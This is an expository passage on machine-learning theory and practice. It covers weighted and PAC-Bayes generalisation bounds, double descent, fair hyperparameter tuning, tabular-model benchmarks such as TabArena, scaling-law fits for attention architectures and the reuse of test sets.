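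Stacking searches the whole convex hull, so with many candidates it can fit noise as the hull of spikes did, and Yao and colleagues add regularisation to stabilise the weights. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) repeats Yao and colleagues' warning that weighted averages cannot reproduce a truth that arises in some other way. Suppose an outcome is the sum of two independent effects with mean 0 and variances 1 and 4, and each model captures one of them. The outcome has variance 5, but any weighted average of the two predictive distributions has a variance between 1 and 4. *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (2021) addresses models that are useful only for some inputs, for which a single set of weights is too crude.

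Other statisticians keep the posterior but change how it responds to the data. Besides adjusting the learning rate, they have proposed replacing the log loss with a loss chosen for the task, and "coarsening", which conditions on the data being close to what a model would produce instead of exactly equal to it. No single approach has become standard. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) cites work on all of these approaches, including the paper by Grünwald and van Ommen.

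## Very flexible classes with a built-in preference for simple solutions

Stacking and exponential weights spread weight over a handful of fitted models. A learner can also spread weight over the members of a single class large enough to fit almost any data. It then excludes nothing in advance, but a prior, a penalty or the training procedure favours some members over others. Large neural networks are the main example.

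Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls such a preference a soft inductive bias, whereas a hard restriction removes hypotheses from the class. For example, a polynomial of degree 15 can be fitted with a penalty of γ^j·w_j² added to the training loss for each coefficient w_j of x^j, with γ above 1. With γ = 2, the penalty on a coefficient of x^10 is 1,024 times the penalty on an equally large constant term. If the data lie on a straight line, the good fit with the smallest penalty is that line, and if they curve, the fit uses higher terms. In Wilson's simulations of three regression problems, the penalised polynomial predicted at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15 at every sample size.

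### Fitting random labels

A class that can fit any labelling of the sample has a VC dimension at least as large as the sample, so VC theory gives no useful guarantee for ERM. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that ordinary image classifiers can be this flexible. They trained a network with 1.6 million parameters on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, without any of the usual regularisers. It fitted every training label and classified 86 per cent of the test images correctly. When they retrained it with the same settings on random labels, it again fitted every training label, but its test accuracy was 10 per cent, the rate for guessing.

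Both networks come from the same class, were trained on the same number of examples and have zero training error. A bound that depends only on these must give both the same value. One network has an error of 0.9, so a valid bound must be at least about 0.9 for the other too, although its error is 0.14. The Rademacher penalty, which measures how well the class can fit random labels, takes its largest possible value here. Bounds based on uniform stability fail for a similar reason, because uniform stability depends on the algorithm and not on the labels.

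The part of the class that training can reach is still too large for the VC argument, because training reached a perfect fit to random labels. Regularisation does not shrink it enough either. On ImageNet, with a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted about 90 per cent of random labels even with its regularisers on. An explanation has to distinguish between the two trained networks themselves.

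### A bound that weights the hypotheses

The description-length bound gave each hypothesis its own share of the permitted failure probability δ, according to the length of its codeword. Any other shares work too, if the learner fixes them in advance. Suppose the class is countable, and fix a weight P(h) for each hypothesis before seeing the data, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error of a single h exceeds its training error by more than t with probability at most e^(−2mt²). Setting this equal to δ·P(h), solving for t and applying the union bound shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in the class satisfies

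error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

The bound no longer depends on the size of the class, only on the weight P(h) of the chosen hypothesis. Setting P(h) = 2^(−L(h)) for a codeword of L(h) bits gives the description-length bound again, with a slightly better constant. For a network that can be described in 10,000 bits, ln(1/P(h)) = 6,931. If it is trained on a million examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is √(6,934/2,000,000), or about 0.059, so a training error of 0.05 guarantees a true error of at most 0.109.

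For CIFAR-10, writing out 1.6 million parameters as 32-bit numbers takes 53 million bits, which gives a gap of 19 on 50,000 examples. A gap of 0.1 requires a description of about 1,440 bits, less than one bit per thousand parameters. Researchers reach this size by training only a few combinations of the weights, then rounding and compressing the results.

The bound can distinguish the two networks in the random-label experiment. Given the images, a network that fits 50,000 random labels determines those labels, and nearly every list of that many labels takes about 166,000 bits to describe. The network's description must therefore be about that long or longer, which makes the bound on the gap at least 1.07. The gap cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, which is correct for random labels. A network that fits the true labels may have a short description, which would give a smaller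 bound.

Structural risk minimisation (SRM) is the special case in which the kth class, H_k, gets a share w_k of the weight, divided equally among its members. If H_k is finite, each member h has weight P(h) = w_k/|H_k|, so ln(1/P(h)) = ln|H_k| + ln(1/w_k). Minimising the bound then means minimising training error plus a penalty that grows with the size of the class and its place in the sequence. For infinite classes, VC bounds replace the ln|H_k| term. ERM on a single finite class corresponds to giving every hypothesis equal weight.

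Weights also let a learner favour a suspected pattern with little loss if the suspicion is wrong. In the segments problem, suppose the learner suspects that the segments are equally wide. It gives half its weight to functions with equal segments and half to functions whose cuts are any multiples of 1/1,000. Within each half, the weight falls as 1/(d(d + 1)) with the number of segments d. On 2,000 examples with δ = 0.05, the function with 100 equal segments has a gap of 0.058, while one with 100 unequal segments has a gap of about 0.29. The gap for unequal segments would still be about 0.29 if the learner gave no extra weight to equal ones, since halving a weight lengthens the description by only one bit. Restricting the class to equal segments could leave a large approximation error if the suspicion were false. Wilson cites a similar finding for neural networks, in which a soft preference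 for rotational symmetry often worked as well as building the symmetry in, and significantly better when the data were only roughly symmetric.

### Averaging over many good solutions

PAC-Bayes theory extends the weighted bound to a learner that returns a probability distribution Q over hypotheses and draws one from it for each prediction. In a form due to McAllester and Maurer, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

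average error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m)).

KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under Q of ln(Q(h)/P(h)). If Q puts all its probability on one hypothesis, the divergence equals ln(1/P(h)), and the bound reduces to the weighted bound apart from a small logarithm. If 1,024 hypotheses fit equally well and each has weight 2^(−10,000), spreading Q evenly over them lowers the divergence from 10,000 bits to 9,990, because the 10 bits needed to specify one of them are no longer required.

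The reduction can be much larger for neural networks. P might give each weight an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and Q might give it a normal distribution with mean w and standard deviation s. The divergence for that weight is ln(1/s) + (s² + w² − 1)/2 nats. A weight that can vary by 0.1 around 0.5 without harm adds 2.8 bits instead of 32, and a weight whose distribution under Q is the same as its prior adds nothing. Solutions that tolerate noise in their weights therefore get better bounds.

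### The tightest bounds for neural networks

By Wilson's account, *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) lowered the error bound for a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10 to 16.6 per cent. Work in 2026 has improved on that figure, mostly by relying on held-out data. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) bound the error of an unmodified network by using a surrogate that is easier to bound. They measure how often the two disagree on unlabelled data, then add a bound on that rate to the surrogate's error bound. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) leave out one fold of the training data at a time and classify its images by their nearest neighbours in the network's last hidden layer.

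| Data | Certified rule | Test error, % | Bound, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Unmodified network (Bazinet and colleagues) | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Compressed network (Bazinet and colleagues) | 15.0 | 20.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Randomised network, PAC-Bayes (Bazinet and colleagues) | 11.3 | 14.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Unmodified network (Göring and colleagues) | 4.3 | 12.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Unmodified network (Göring and colleagues) | 19.4 | 44.6 |
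| ImageNet | Nearest neighbours on pretrained features (Göring and colleagues) | 20.9 | 23.1 |

The 12.4 per cent is the sum of three measured rates and allowances for sampling fluctuation. The nearest-neighbour rule errs on 5.7 per cent of the left-out images, it disagrees with the network trained without those images on 1.8 per cent, and that network disagrees with the final one on 1.2 per cent of separate unlabelled images. The proof uses no prior over weights.

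Bazinet and colleagues' PAC-Bayes result does use a prior, but they obtained it by training on 60 or 70 per cent of the images. The divergence from that prior was only about 1.6 nats (2.3 bits), so nearly all the learning had happened before they applied the bound, and the remaining images served mainly as a test set. Their 1.8 per cent on MNIST comes from a surrogate trained on a random subset and tested on the rest, which is also the hold-out method.

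Testing on labelled data is therefore a better way to measure a network's error. The network with 4.3 per cent test error on 10,000 images has, by Hoeffding's inequality, an error of at most 5.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, which is much tighter than 12.4 per cent. Weighted bounds matter more as candidate explanations of why a network predicts well, and *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds* claims that compressibility alone can explain many of the facts. *Position* (2025), an audit of such measures, disputes this because it found that the bounds were tight mainly because the compressed network had a large training error, which the original network lacks. The divergence term also stayed almost flat as the training set grew, although the learning problem becomes easier with more data.

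*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) applies a sharper weighted bound to language models with up to 12 billion parameters. With 20 training tokens (word fragments) per parameter and 3 bits per parameter, describing the model takes only 0.15 bits per token. In the paper's worked example, the bound on the gap is about 1.8 nats per token, on top of a training loss of about 2, while uniform guessing has a loss of about 11. The guarantee covers fresh next tokens after the contexts in the training text, but not new documents. Other language-model bounds are weaker. The one in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) is 14.8 bits for the small model GPT-2, against 15.6 for guessing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats later training of a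 language model, where the code has to describe only the change from the pretrained weights.

### Double descent

In the segments problem, true error first fell and then rose as the class grew. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, reported that this U-shaped curve is only the first part of a longer one. They fitted 10,000 handwritten digits by least squares, using N random features of each image. Test error fell and then rose as N approached 10,000, the interpolation threshold, where the model had just enough features to fit the training data perfectly and its predictions were useless. Beyond the threshold, test error fell again, to below the bottom of the U. They called this double descent and also found it in small neural networks, random forests and boosting.

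Past the threshold, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the data, and Belkin and colleagues choose the shortest one. Gradient descent started at zero reaches the same vector, because each step adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights, and the only such combination that fits all the labels is the shortest vector that does. A larger class contains shorter perfect fits. In one of their examples, with ten data points, the scaled length of the coefficient vector fell from 695 with 40 features to 159 with 4,000, and the fitted curve became visibly smoother.

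Linear regression with independent standard normal features shows where the peak comes from. With m examples and p coefficients, label noise of variance 1 adds p/(m − p − 1) to the expected squared error below the threshold p = m, and m/(p − m − 1) above it. When p exceeds m, the shortest solution also captures only a fraction m/p of the signal. For 100 examples, these formulas give the following values.

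| Coefficients | Error from noise | Share of the signal missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 110 | 11 | 0.09 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Close to the threshold there is barely any choice among fits, so the coefficients become huge to reproduce the noise. Far beyond it, the noise spreads over many small coefficients. In this example the signal spreads out too, so a larger model is not necessarily better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains in general terms that error still divides into bias and variance, but the variance does not have to keep rising as the model grows.

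Belkin and colleagues present the curve as marking the limits of classical analysis. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue instead that its shape comes from using the parameter count as the horizontal axis. In the forest experiment, the parameter count first rises because a single tree gets more leaves, then, once that tree can grow no further, because more trees are averaged. When the two are varied separately, error follows a U- or L-shaped curve as leaves are added and only falls as trees are added. Curth and colleagues could move the peak, or remove it, by starting to add trees earlier. In the regression experiment, the shortest solution is an ordinary least-squares fit on m directions extracted from the features without using the labels. Adding features beyond the threshold improves those directions without adding fitted coefficients.

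Curth and colleagues then replace the parameter count with an effective number of parameters. Each of these methods predicts a weighted sum of the training labels, and the effective number is the number of training examples, m, times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over test inputs. A rule that copies the label of the nearest of 10,000 examples has 10,000 effective parameters, and one that averages the ten nearest has 1,000. An average of ten full-grown trees is closer to the ten-neighbour rule, so adding trees lowers the complexity. Plotted against this number, all three curves return to a U shape. The argument does not cover deep networks.

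Wilson extends a similar explanation to deep networks using effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions in which changing the weights noticeably raises the training loss. Effective dimensionality grows up to the threshold and then shrinks, because larger networks have relatively more solutions that tolerate changes in the weights. Wilson shows it tracking the second descent in a linear model, but Curth and colleagues say it does not fall past the threshold in linear regression and so cannot explain the second descent there.

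Later evidence supports the criticism of Belkin and colleagues' axis, but double descent remains a real effect in neural networks. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) points out that their study initialised small and large networks differently, and that on the digits the second descent starts exactly where the initialisation changes. It still finds double descent in the number of hidden units, and its own complexity measure eventually falls as networks grow. Göring and colleagues trained networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10, with up to 20 per cent of the labels corrupted. The nearest-neighbour error of the last hidden layer fell steadily with width, and the hump appeared only in the disagreement between the nearest-neighbour rule and the network's final linear layer. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that double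 descent should not appear when training stops early, which is common in practice.

There is still a trade-off between fit and the complexity of the function that training selects, but the number of parameters in the class is a poor guide to that complexity. Even Belkin and colleagues explain the second descent in test error by a preference for small coefficients, so the disagreement is largely about whether this explanation replaces the classical theory or applies it.

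### When the preference is wrong

A class that can represent nearly any function has almost no approximation error, but learning then depends on how the weights are spread over its rules. Minimising the weighted bound gives an oracle inequality, which guarantees that the chosen rule's error is not much more than the smallest value, over all h, of h's error plus its penalty. A perfect rule that takes ten million bits to describe has a penalty of 1.9 on a million examples. Since error never exceeds 1, that rule does nothing to improve the guarantee. Some rules must have large penalties because the weights add up to at most 1. Of the 2^2,000 ways to label 2,000 inputs, fewer than one in a thousand can have a weight above 2^(−1,990). The no-free-lunch theorem therefore applies to soft preferences as well, and the learner succeeds only if the weights suit the problem.

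Wilson's case for description length is that trained networks and real-world data both tend towards functions with short descriptions. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that this is an assumption about the world. They repeat Sterkenburg's earlier argument that the classical theorems concern the size of a class, not the simplicity of its members, and they know of no theorem that makes an individual function predict well because it is smooth, short or small in norm. They think compression bounds are no exception, since these become tight only if some rule that fits the data happens to be short in the chosen language. They consider several defences of the assumption, for example that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in it, but endorse none.

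In the segments problem, a plausible notion of simplicity misses a detail that can greatly affect the error. Suppose one label in five is flipped, and the learner fits every label with as few switches as possible. This fixes the number of switches, but each switch can go anywhere between two neighbouring examples with different labels. If every switch is halfway, the function is wrong around each flipped example, and it disagrees with the clean target on about 20 per cent of inputs, however large the sample. If every switch is right next to the example whose label is locally rarer, most flipped examples produce only spikes of almost no width. The function is then wrong mainly in the gaps between two neighbouring flipped examples, which make up about 4 per cent of inputs. Both functions have the same number of segments, so a preference for few segments cannot choose between them.

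## How practitioners compare model families

No theorem establishes in advance which model family to prefer, so practitioners compare families by experiment. A model family, such as boosted decision trees or neural networks, is a group of hypothesis classes together with a way of training them. In a careful comparison, practitioners find out what limits the current model, tune every family with the same effort, and test the best-performing models on data that was not used to train or choose them.

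### Is the class or the sample the limit?

The training error and the gap between it and the validation error, which is the error on held-out examples, give a first diagnosis. In the segments problem with a clean target of 100 equal segments, two learners can both have an error of about 0.25 on new data for different reasons. ERM over H_100 on 200 examples fits its sample perfectly, so the gap accounts for all of its 0.24 error. ERM over H_50 on 20,000 examples has a training error of about 0.23 and a true error just above 0.25, so the gap accounts for very little. Ten times as much data would cut the H_100 learner's error to about 0.025, but the H_50 learner needs a larger class because no amount of data will take its error below 0.25.

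High training error with a small gap means that opt is high for the class, either because the labels are noisy or because the class is too small. To find out which, practitioners try a larger class. If the error falls, the original class was too small. Otherwise, noise is a likely cause, though a different class might still lower the error.

Training error is harder to interpret when ERM is computationally hard, because a high value can mean either that the class contains no good rule or that the algorithm failed to find one. Large neural networks often fit every training label, even random ones, so their training error doesn't show whether the class suits the problem.

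A learning curve plots error on new data against the number of training examples. If the curve is still falling steeply, more data should help, and if it has flattened, a different class is the better choice. This reading assumes that the curve has a regular shape. The parity problem is an extreme exception, because its curve looks flat before the error suddenly drops. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) separates well-behaved curves, on which more data improves performance, from ill-behaved ones, on which it does not. An earlier database of curves from hundreds of classification datasets had suggested that the large majority are well-behaved. *LCDB 1.1* (2025) calls that conclusion premature, because a new database with more points per curve contains more ill-behaved ones. Rescaling the features before training can repair some of them.

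### Estimating the best linear error without fitting

A linear model with 10,000 features can fit any 2,000 examples perfectly, so its training error is 0 whether or not the features are useful. Kong and Valiant (2018), in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, showed that such a sample can still be used to estimate how well the best linear function would predict. Fitting a useful linear function of d features takes on the order of d examples, but estimating the best one's error takes only on the order of √d.

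Suppose the features are uncorrelated, the labels are real numbers, and all of them have mean 0 and variance 1. The method has three steps:

1. For every pair of examples, multiply the two labels together, and multiply the result by the inner product of the two inputs.
2. Average these products over all pairs.
3. Subtract this average from the average squared label.

Each coefficient of the best linear function is the expected value of the label times the corresponding feature, and the squared coefficients sum to the share of label variance that the function explains. For two independent examples, the product in step 1 has this sum as its expected value, so step 3 estimates the variance that the best linear function leaves unexplained. A sample of 2,000 examples gives very little information about any one of 10,000 coefficients, but the errors largely cancel in the sum. If the labels are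 unrelated to the inputs, the average over pairs has a standard deviation of about 0.07. The shortest coefficient vector that fits the same data perfectly would recover only about a fifth of any signal.

This calculation assumes nothing about how the labels arise except a bound on extreme values, so the estimate is agnostic. Kong and Valiant suggest using it to decide which data to collect. Before paying for a larger genetic dataset, someone with genetic measurements for a few hundred patients could estimate whether it would predict a disease.

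When features are correlated in an unknown way, the method needs on the order of d^(1−√ε) examples for an error of order ε, or about 1,600 for d = 10,000 and ε = 0.04, ignoring constants. The proof assumes that the labels are a linear function plus independent noise. Unlabelled data can help by showing how the features are correlated, so that the analyst can remove the correlation first. If the signal lies in directions in which the inputs hardly vary, no method can detect it from so few examples.

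Classification is harder, and Kong and Valiant's guarantee for it covers only Gaussian inputs with labels from a logistic model. For arbitrary data, it is NP-hard even to distinguish data that some halfspace classifies with 99 per cent accuracy from data on which no halfspace reaches 51 per cent.

### Tuning every family with the same effort

Most methods have hyperparameters, which are settings the analyst fixes before training, such as the learning rate of a network or the depth of a decision tree. Analysts usually train many configurations and keep the one with the lowest validation error. The hold-out bound limits how much worse this configuration can be than the best one they trained. But its validation error tends to be lower than its true error, because it scored best partly by luck.

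Suppose a family has 200 configurations, each with a true error of 0.20, and the analyst tests them on 500 validation examples. If the configurations make independent mistakes, the lowest validation error will be about 0.15. For a second family with only ten such configurations, it will be about 0.17. The first family appears better only because the analyst tried more configurations. In real comparisons the mistakes overlap, which makes the effect smaller, but it still favours the family that received more tuning.

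Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, cite Varma and Simon (2006) and Cawley and Talbot (2010) for the finding that this bias also affects cross-validation. **Nested cross-validation** removes it by keeping the choice of configuration away from the final test:

1. Divide the data into outer folds and set one aside.
2. On the remaining data, use ordinary cross-validation to choose a configuration.
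3. Train that configuration on the remaining data, and measure its error on the outer fold.
4. Repeat for every outer fold and average the errors.

The average estimates the error of the whole procedure, including the choice of configuration, and different outer folds may lead to different choices. (The nested cross-validation of Bates and colleagues serves another purpose, which is to produce valid confidence intervals.)

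An equal budget can mean equal numbers of configurations or equal computing time. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, gave each model about 400 random configurations per dataset, starting with its default settings. They shuffled the order of the configurations 15 times and, at each step, recorded the test score of the configuration with the best validation score so far. This shows how the ranking depends on the budget. Neural networks took longer per configuration than trees, so equal counts gave them more computing time.

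Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, used a default and 200 random configurations for each tunable model, eight inner folds, and 9 or 30 outer splits depending on the size of the dataset, so each of these models needed 14,472 or 48,240 fits per dataset. The whole study trained about 25 million models in about 15 years of computing time. Replacing the inner cross-validation with a single held-out split made every model look much weaker and favoured models that already average several fits.

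### Trees, networks and pretrained models on tabular data

Tabular data, in which rows are cases and columns are measurements of different kinds, has been the main testing ground for comparing model families. Grinsztajn and colleagues compared three tree-based models with four neural networks on 45 datasets of about 10,000 examples. The tree-based models included gradient-boosted trees, which add many small decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. The tree-based models performed better than the neural networks at every tuning budget.

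Trees and neural networks can both approximate almost any function, so Grinsztajn and colleagues looked for a difference in the kinds of functions they tend to learn. When they smoothed the target function in the training data, the trees became much less accurate, while the networks hardly changed. This suggests that the real targets are irregular and that the networks were already failing to fit the irregular parts. Decision trees learn piecewise constant functions, like those in the segments problem, and are not biased toward smooth ones. Tabular datasets also have many useless columns, which hurt simple networks more than trees. Removing up to half of the columns made little difference to a boosted-tree model.

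The ranking changed once benchmarks allowed ensembling. Erickson and colleagues tested 16 models on 51 datasets, which they manually selected from 1,053. When each model used only its best configuration, CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, ranked first. Post-hoc ensembling combines the predictions of several configurations, weighted by their validation results. With it, the top three were TabM, LightGBM and RealMLP, of which TabM and RealMLP are neural networks. A combination of all the models beat every individual model.

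TabArena ranks models by Elo rating, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means an expected ten wins for every loss. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists the ratings of 99 methods on the 51 datasets as of October 31, 2026. The ratings of several conventional models show how much a model's rating depends on tuning.

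| Model | Type | Default settings | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,361 | 1,389 | 1,400 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,184 | 1,368 | 1,411 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1,209 | 1,336 | 1,359 |
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1,220 | 1,406 | 1,476 |
| TabM | Neural network | 1,284 | 1,372 | 1,422 |
| Linear model | Linear | 861 | 949 | 988 |

With default settings, CatBoost should beat RealMLP in about 69 per cent of comparisons. Tuning adds 186 points to RealMLP's score and 28 to CatBoost's, which puts RealMLP slightly ahead, but the difference is well within the uncertainty. Ensembling widens the lead to 76 points. Someone who compared a tuned new network with CatBoost at default settings could therefore report a win that came mostly from the tuning.

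Pretrained models are now well ahead of all of these. TabPFN, which started this line of work, is a transformer trained on many artificial datasets. Given the labelled examples from a new dataset, it predicts labels for new rows in one pass, without training on that dataset. The artificial datasets act as a prior, since they determine which patterns the model tends to predict. When Cheng and colleagues improved only the artificial data for an existing model, its rating on regression rose by 228 points.

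In the 2025 comparison, TabPFNv2 could handle at most 10,000 training examples and 500 columns, and it clearly led on the 33 datasets within those limits. *TabPFN-3* (2026), published in May, reported that a version that does extra computation at prediction time led every model from outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 points. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), published in September, introduced a successor that accepts tables with up to a million rows and 6,000 columns and ranked first among 89 methods. By the end of October, Kumo-Tabular and LimiX-2 had overtaken it, with ratings of 1,957 and 1,948 against its 1,859, and the standard version of TabPFN-3 was twelfth. All of these models use default settings. Kumo-Tabular's rating implies that it should beat a tuned and ensembled RealMLP in about 94 per cent of comparisons.

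Pretrained models have a smaller lead when rows are not independent. TabArena includes only datasets for which a random split suits the task. BeyondArena, a benchmark with 142 datasets, adds tasks in which the test rows come from a later period or a new group, such as a hospital absent from the training data. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduced BeyondArena, reported that pretrained models did well with up to 100,000 training rows but lost to tuned conventional methods on larger or grouped data. TabICLv2, a pretrained model, is 85 points ahead of the ensembled RealMLP on TabArena but 31 points behind it on BeyondArena's classification datasets.

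Prior Labs, the vendor of TabPFN-3.5, reports that the model leads BeyondArena overall, but that tuned and ensembled networks remain best on grouped, temporal and large datasets. In its tests, TabPFN-3.5 matches those networks on grouped and temporal data, excluding tables with more than 100,000 rows. On some grouped datasets, Prior Labs gave its models the group identifier, which departs somewhat from the benchmark's procedure.

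Smaller design choices also affect the rankings. *FTFM* (2026) compared pretrained models with and without the averaging each performs at prediction time, and found that performance depends on the quality of this averaging. FTFM itself ranked among the top three of 72 methods on TabArena's 38 classification datasets. It is twentieth in Cheng and colleagues' overall table, partly because the table gives it the same results as a default random forest on the 13 regression datasets, evidently as a placeholder.

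### Extrapolating from small networks to large ones

Tuning 200 configurations is impossible when a single training run costs millions of dollars. Developers of large language models instead compare architectures by training small versions and extrapolating. They train each architecture at several sizes and on several amounts of text, and then fit a curve to the resulting losses. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the form

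L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the average log loss per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fit chooses E, A, B, α and β separately for each architecture.

Many recent comparisons concern attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates each token to earlier ones. Standard attention requires a lot of computation on long texts, so developers build hybrid architectures that replace some of it with variants that need less. In *Olmo Hybrid*, the fitted curves for the hybrid and for a network that uses only the replacement layers lie below the transformer's at the same amount of computation or the same size.

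A fitted curve is more credible if it predicts runs that were not used to fit it. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) describes such a test for seven architectures. The fit used 18 runs at the three smallest scales and was checked against six runs at the next scale. The curves also agreed with measured losses at a larger scale, 480 million parameters. This is again the hold-out method, but the held-out runs are larger than the fitted ones, so it tests extrapolation.

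### What the fitted constant does and does not measure

The formula E + A/N^α + B/D^β resembles the decomposition of error into noise, approximation error and estimation error. The term B/D^β shrinks with more data, A/N^α shrinks as the network grows, and E stays constant. But this resemblance alone does not show that E measures the unpredictability of language, or that A/N^α measures the approximation error of networks with N parameters.

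If the fitted curve is right at infinite size, E is the entropy of the text, the lowest possible log loss, plus any part of the model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution that never disappears. That remainder can come from limits of the architecture, such as how much text it can take into account, or from training that fails to find the best weights. Nobody knows the entropy of natural text, so E alone does not show whether any approximation error remains. The entropy is the same for every architecture trained on the same text, so a difference in E between two architectures could show that one has a larger remainder, but only if the fits are accurate enough.

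They may not be, because E describes infinitely large networks, while the data come from small ones. Two invented curves, which leave out the data term, illustrate the problem. If x is the size of a network relative to the smallest one, curve P is 2.0 + x^(−0.3) and curve Q is 1.8 + 1.2x^(−0.23).

| Relative size x | Curve P | Curve Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 2.66 | 2.67 |
| 16 | 2.44 | 2.43 |
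| 1,000 | 2.13 | 2.05 |
| Infinite | 2.00 | 1.80 |

Between sizes 1 and 16, the curves differ by at most about 0.013, which could easily be less than the variation between training runs. Someone who fitted the formula to runs in this range could therefore obtain either value of E, even though the two values differ by 0.2.

The analyst also chooses whether to include a constant in the fitted curve. *On The Application of Linear Attention in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) fits training loss with aN^(−α), which has no constant. Such a formula can describe the measured range well, but using it means assuming that loss tends to 0 as the network grows.

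A model with low loss may still lack an ability that users want. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, the hybrid models had nearly the same loss as standard attention at all amounts of training data. Average loss did not reveal the large gaps on a measure of prediction from long texts, which appeared with little training data and shrank with more.

### Where rankings cross

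In the invented example, P is slightly better up to a sample size of about 16, and Q is better beyond it. Rankings of model families generally cross like this when one family has a strong inductive bias that helps on small samples and another can make better use of more data. In the segments problem with noisy labels, a class with few segments does better than H_100 on small samples and worse on large ones.

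*Every Attention Matters* (2025) shows how such a pattern affects design. Its hybrid architecture places one standard attention layer after every M layers of a type that needs less compute. When loss was plotted against compute, the hybrids had lower loss than standard attention throughout, and a high ratio, M = 7, did well with large amounts of compute. The developers chose M = 7 for Ring-flash-linear-2.0 and M = 4 for the smaller Ring-mini-linear-2.0.

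Rankings can also change when components go into a larger design. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compared attention layers that need less computation than standard attention, both on their own and in hybrids. With 340 million parameters, the GatedDeltaNet layer was the most accurate on its own, but a hybrid with six HGRN2 layers for each standard attention layer beat it by 1.2 percentage points. With 1.3 billion parameters, GatedDeltaNet again led on its own, but the best GatedDeltaNet and HGRN2 hybrids performed equally well. Someone who relied on tests of the separate layers would have chosen the wrong design at the smaller size.

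### Reusing a test set for years

Once a test set is public, researchers try new ideas on it and use the results to design the next model. The candidates then depend on the test data, so the hold-out bound does not apply.

If 400 rules guess at random on a test set of 10,000 examples with two labels, the best will score about 51.5 per cent by luck. Flipping the answers of every rule that scored below 50 per cent and then taking a majority vote of all 400 gives a score of about 56 per cent on the same test set, although the vote's true accuracy is still 50 per cent. The vote gains more because it uses all 400 scores.

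Evidence from real research was more reassuring. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Fregonara and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 3 to 15 per cent on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 per cent on ImageNet, but the ranking of models stayed the same. Most of the drop came from small differences between the old and new images, not from overfitting.

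In the same year, Roelofs and colleagues studied machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle, where competitors see their scores on a public test set but the final ranking uses a private one. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), the study found little evidence of substantial overfitting in about a hundred competitions. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes findings of this kind as deeply surprising.

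*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) attributes part of the effect to the similarity of competing models. If two models make mostly the same mistakes, comparing them on the same test set carries little risk of a misleading result, because only the examples on which they differ can affect the comparison. Blum and Hardt proposed another, compatible explanation in 2015. Researchers mainly respond when a model clearly beats the previous record, so they don't use the results of most submissions.

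### Evidence from 2026

Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect of tuning on the test set itself. For each of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, they drew 30 random splits of the data, trained 30 random configurations on each split (36,000 models in total), and chose the best once by validation score and once by test score. Choosing by test score inflated the results in every case, but the inflation was small relative to other sources of variation, such as the choice of split. The ranking of models hardly changed when all were tuned the same way. Comparing a model tuned on the test set with one tuned on validation data remains unfair. The experiment covers one round of random search, so it does not show the effect of years of adaptive reuse.

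Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested whether successful strategies avoid overfitting because they are simple to describe. They had AI agents, built on Anthropic's Claude, develop models for eight tasks while seeing validation scores. Another agent then condensed each strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh agent given only this prompt and the training data largely matched the original performance. One strategy for training a language model still worked when compressed to 16 tokens but failed at 8, when the description lost details such as the batch size.

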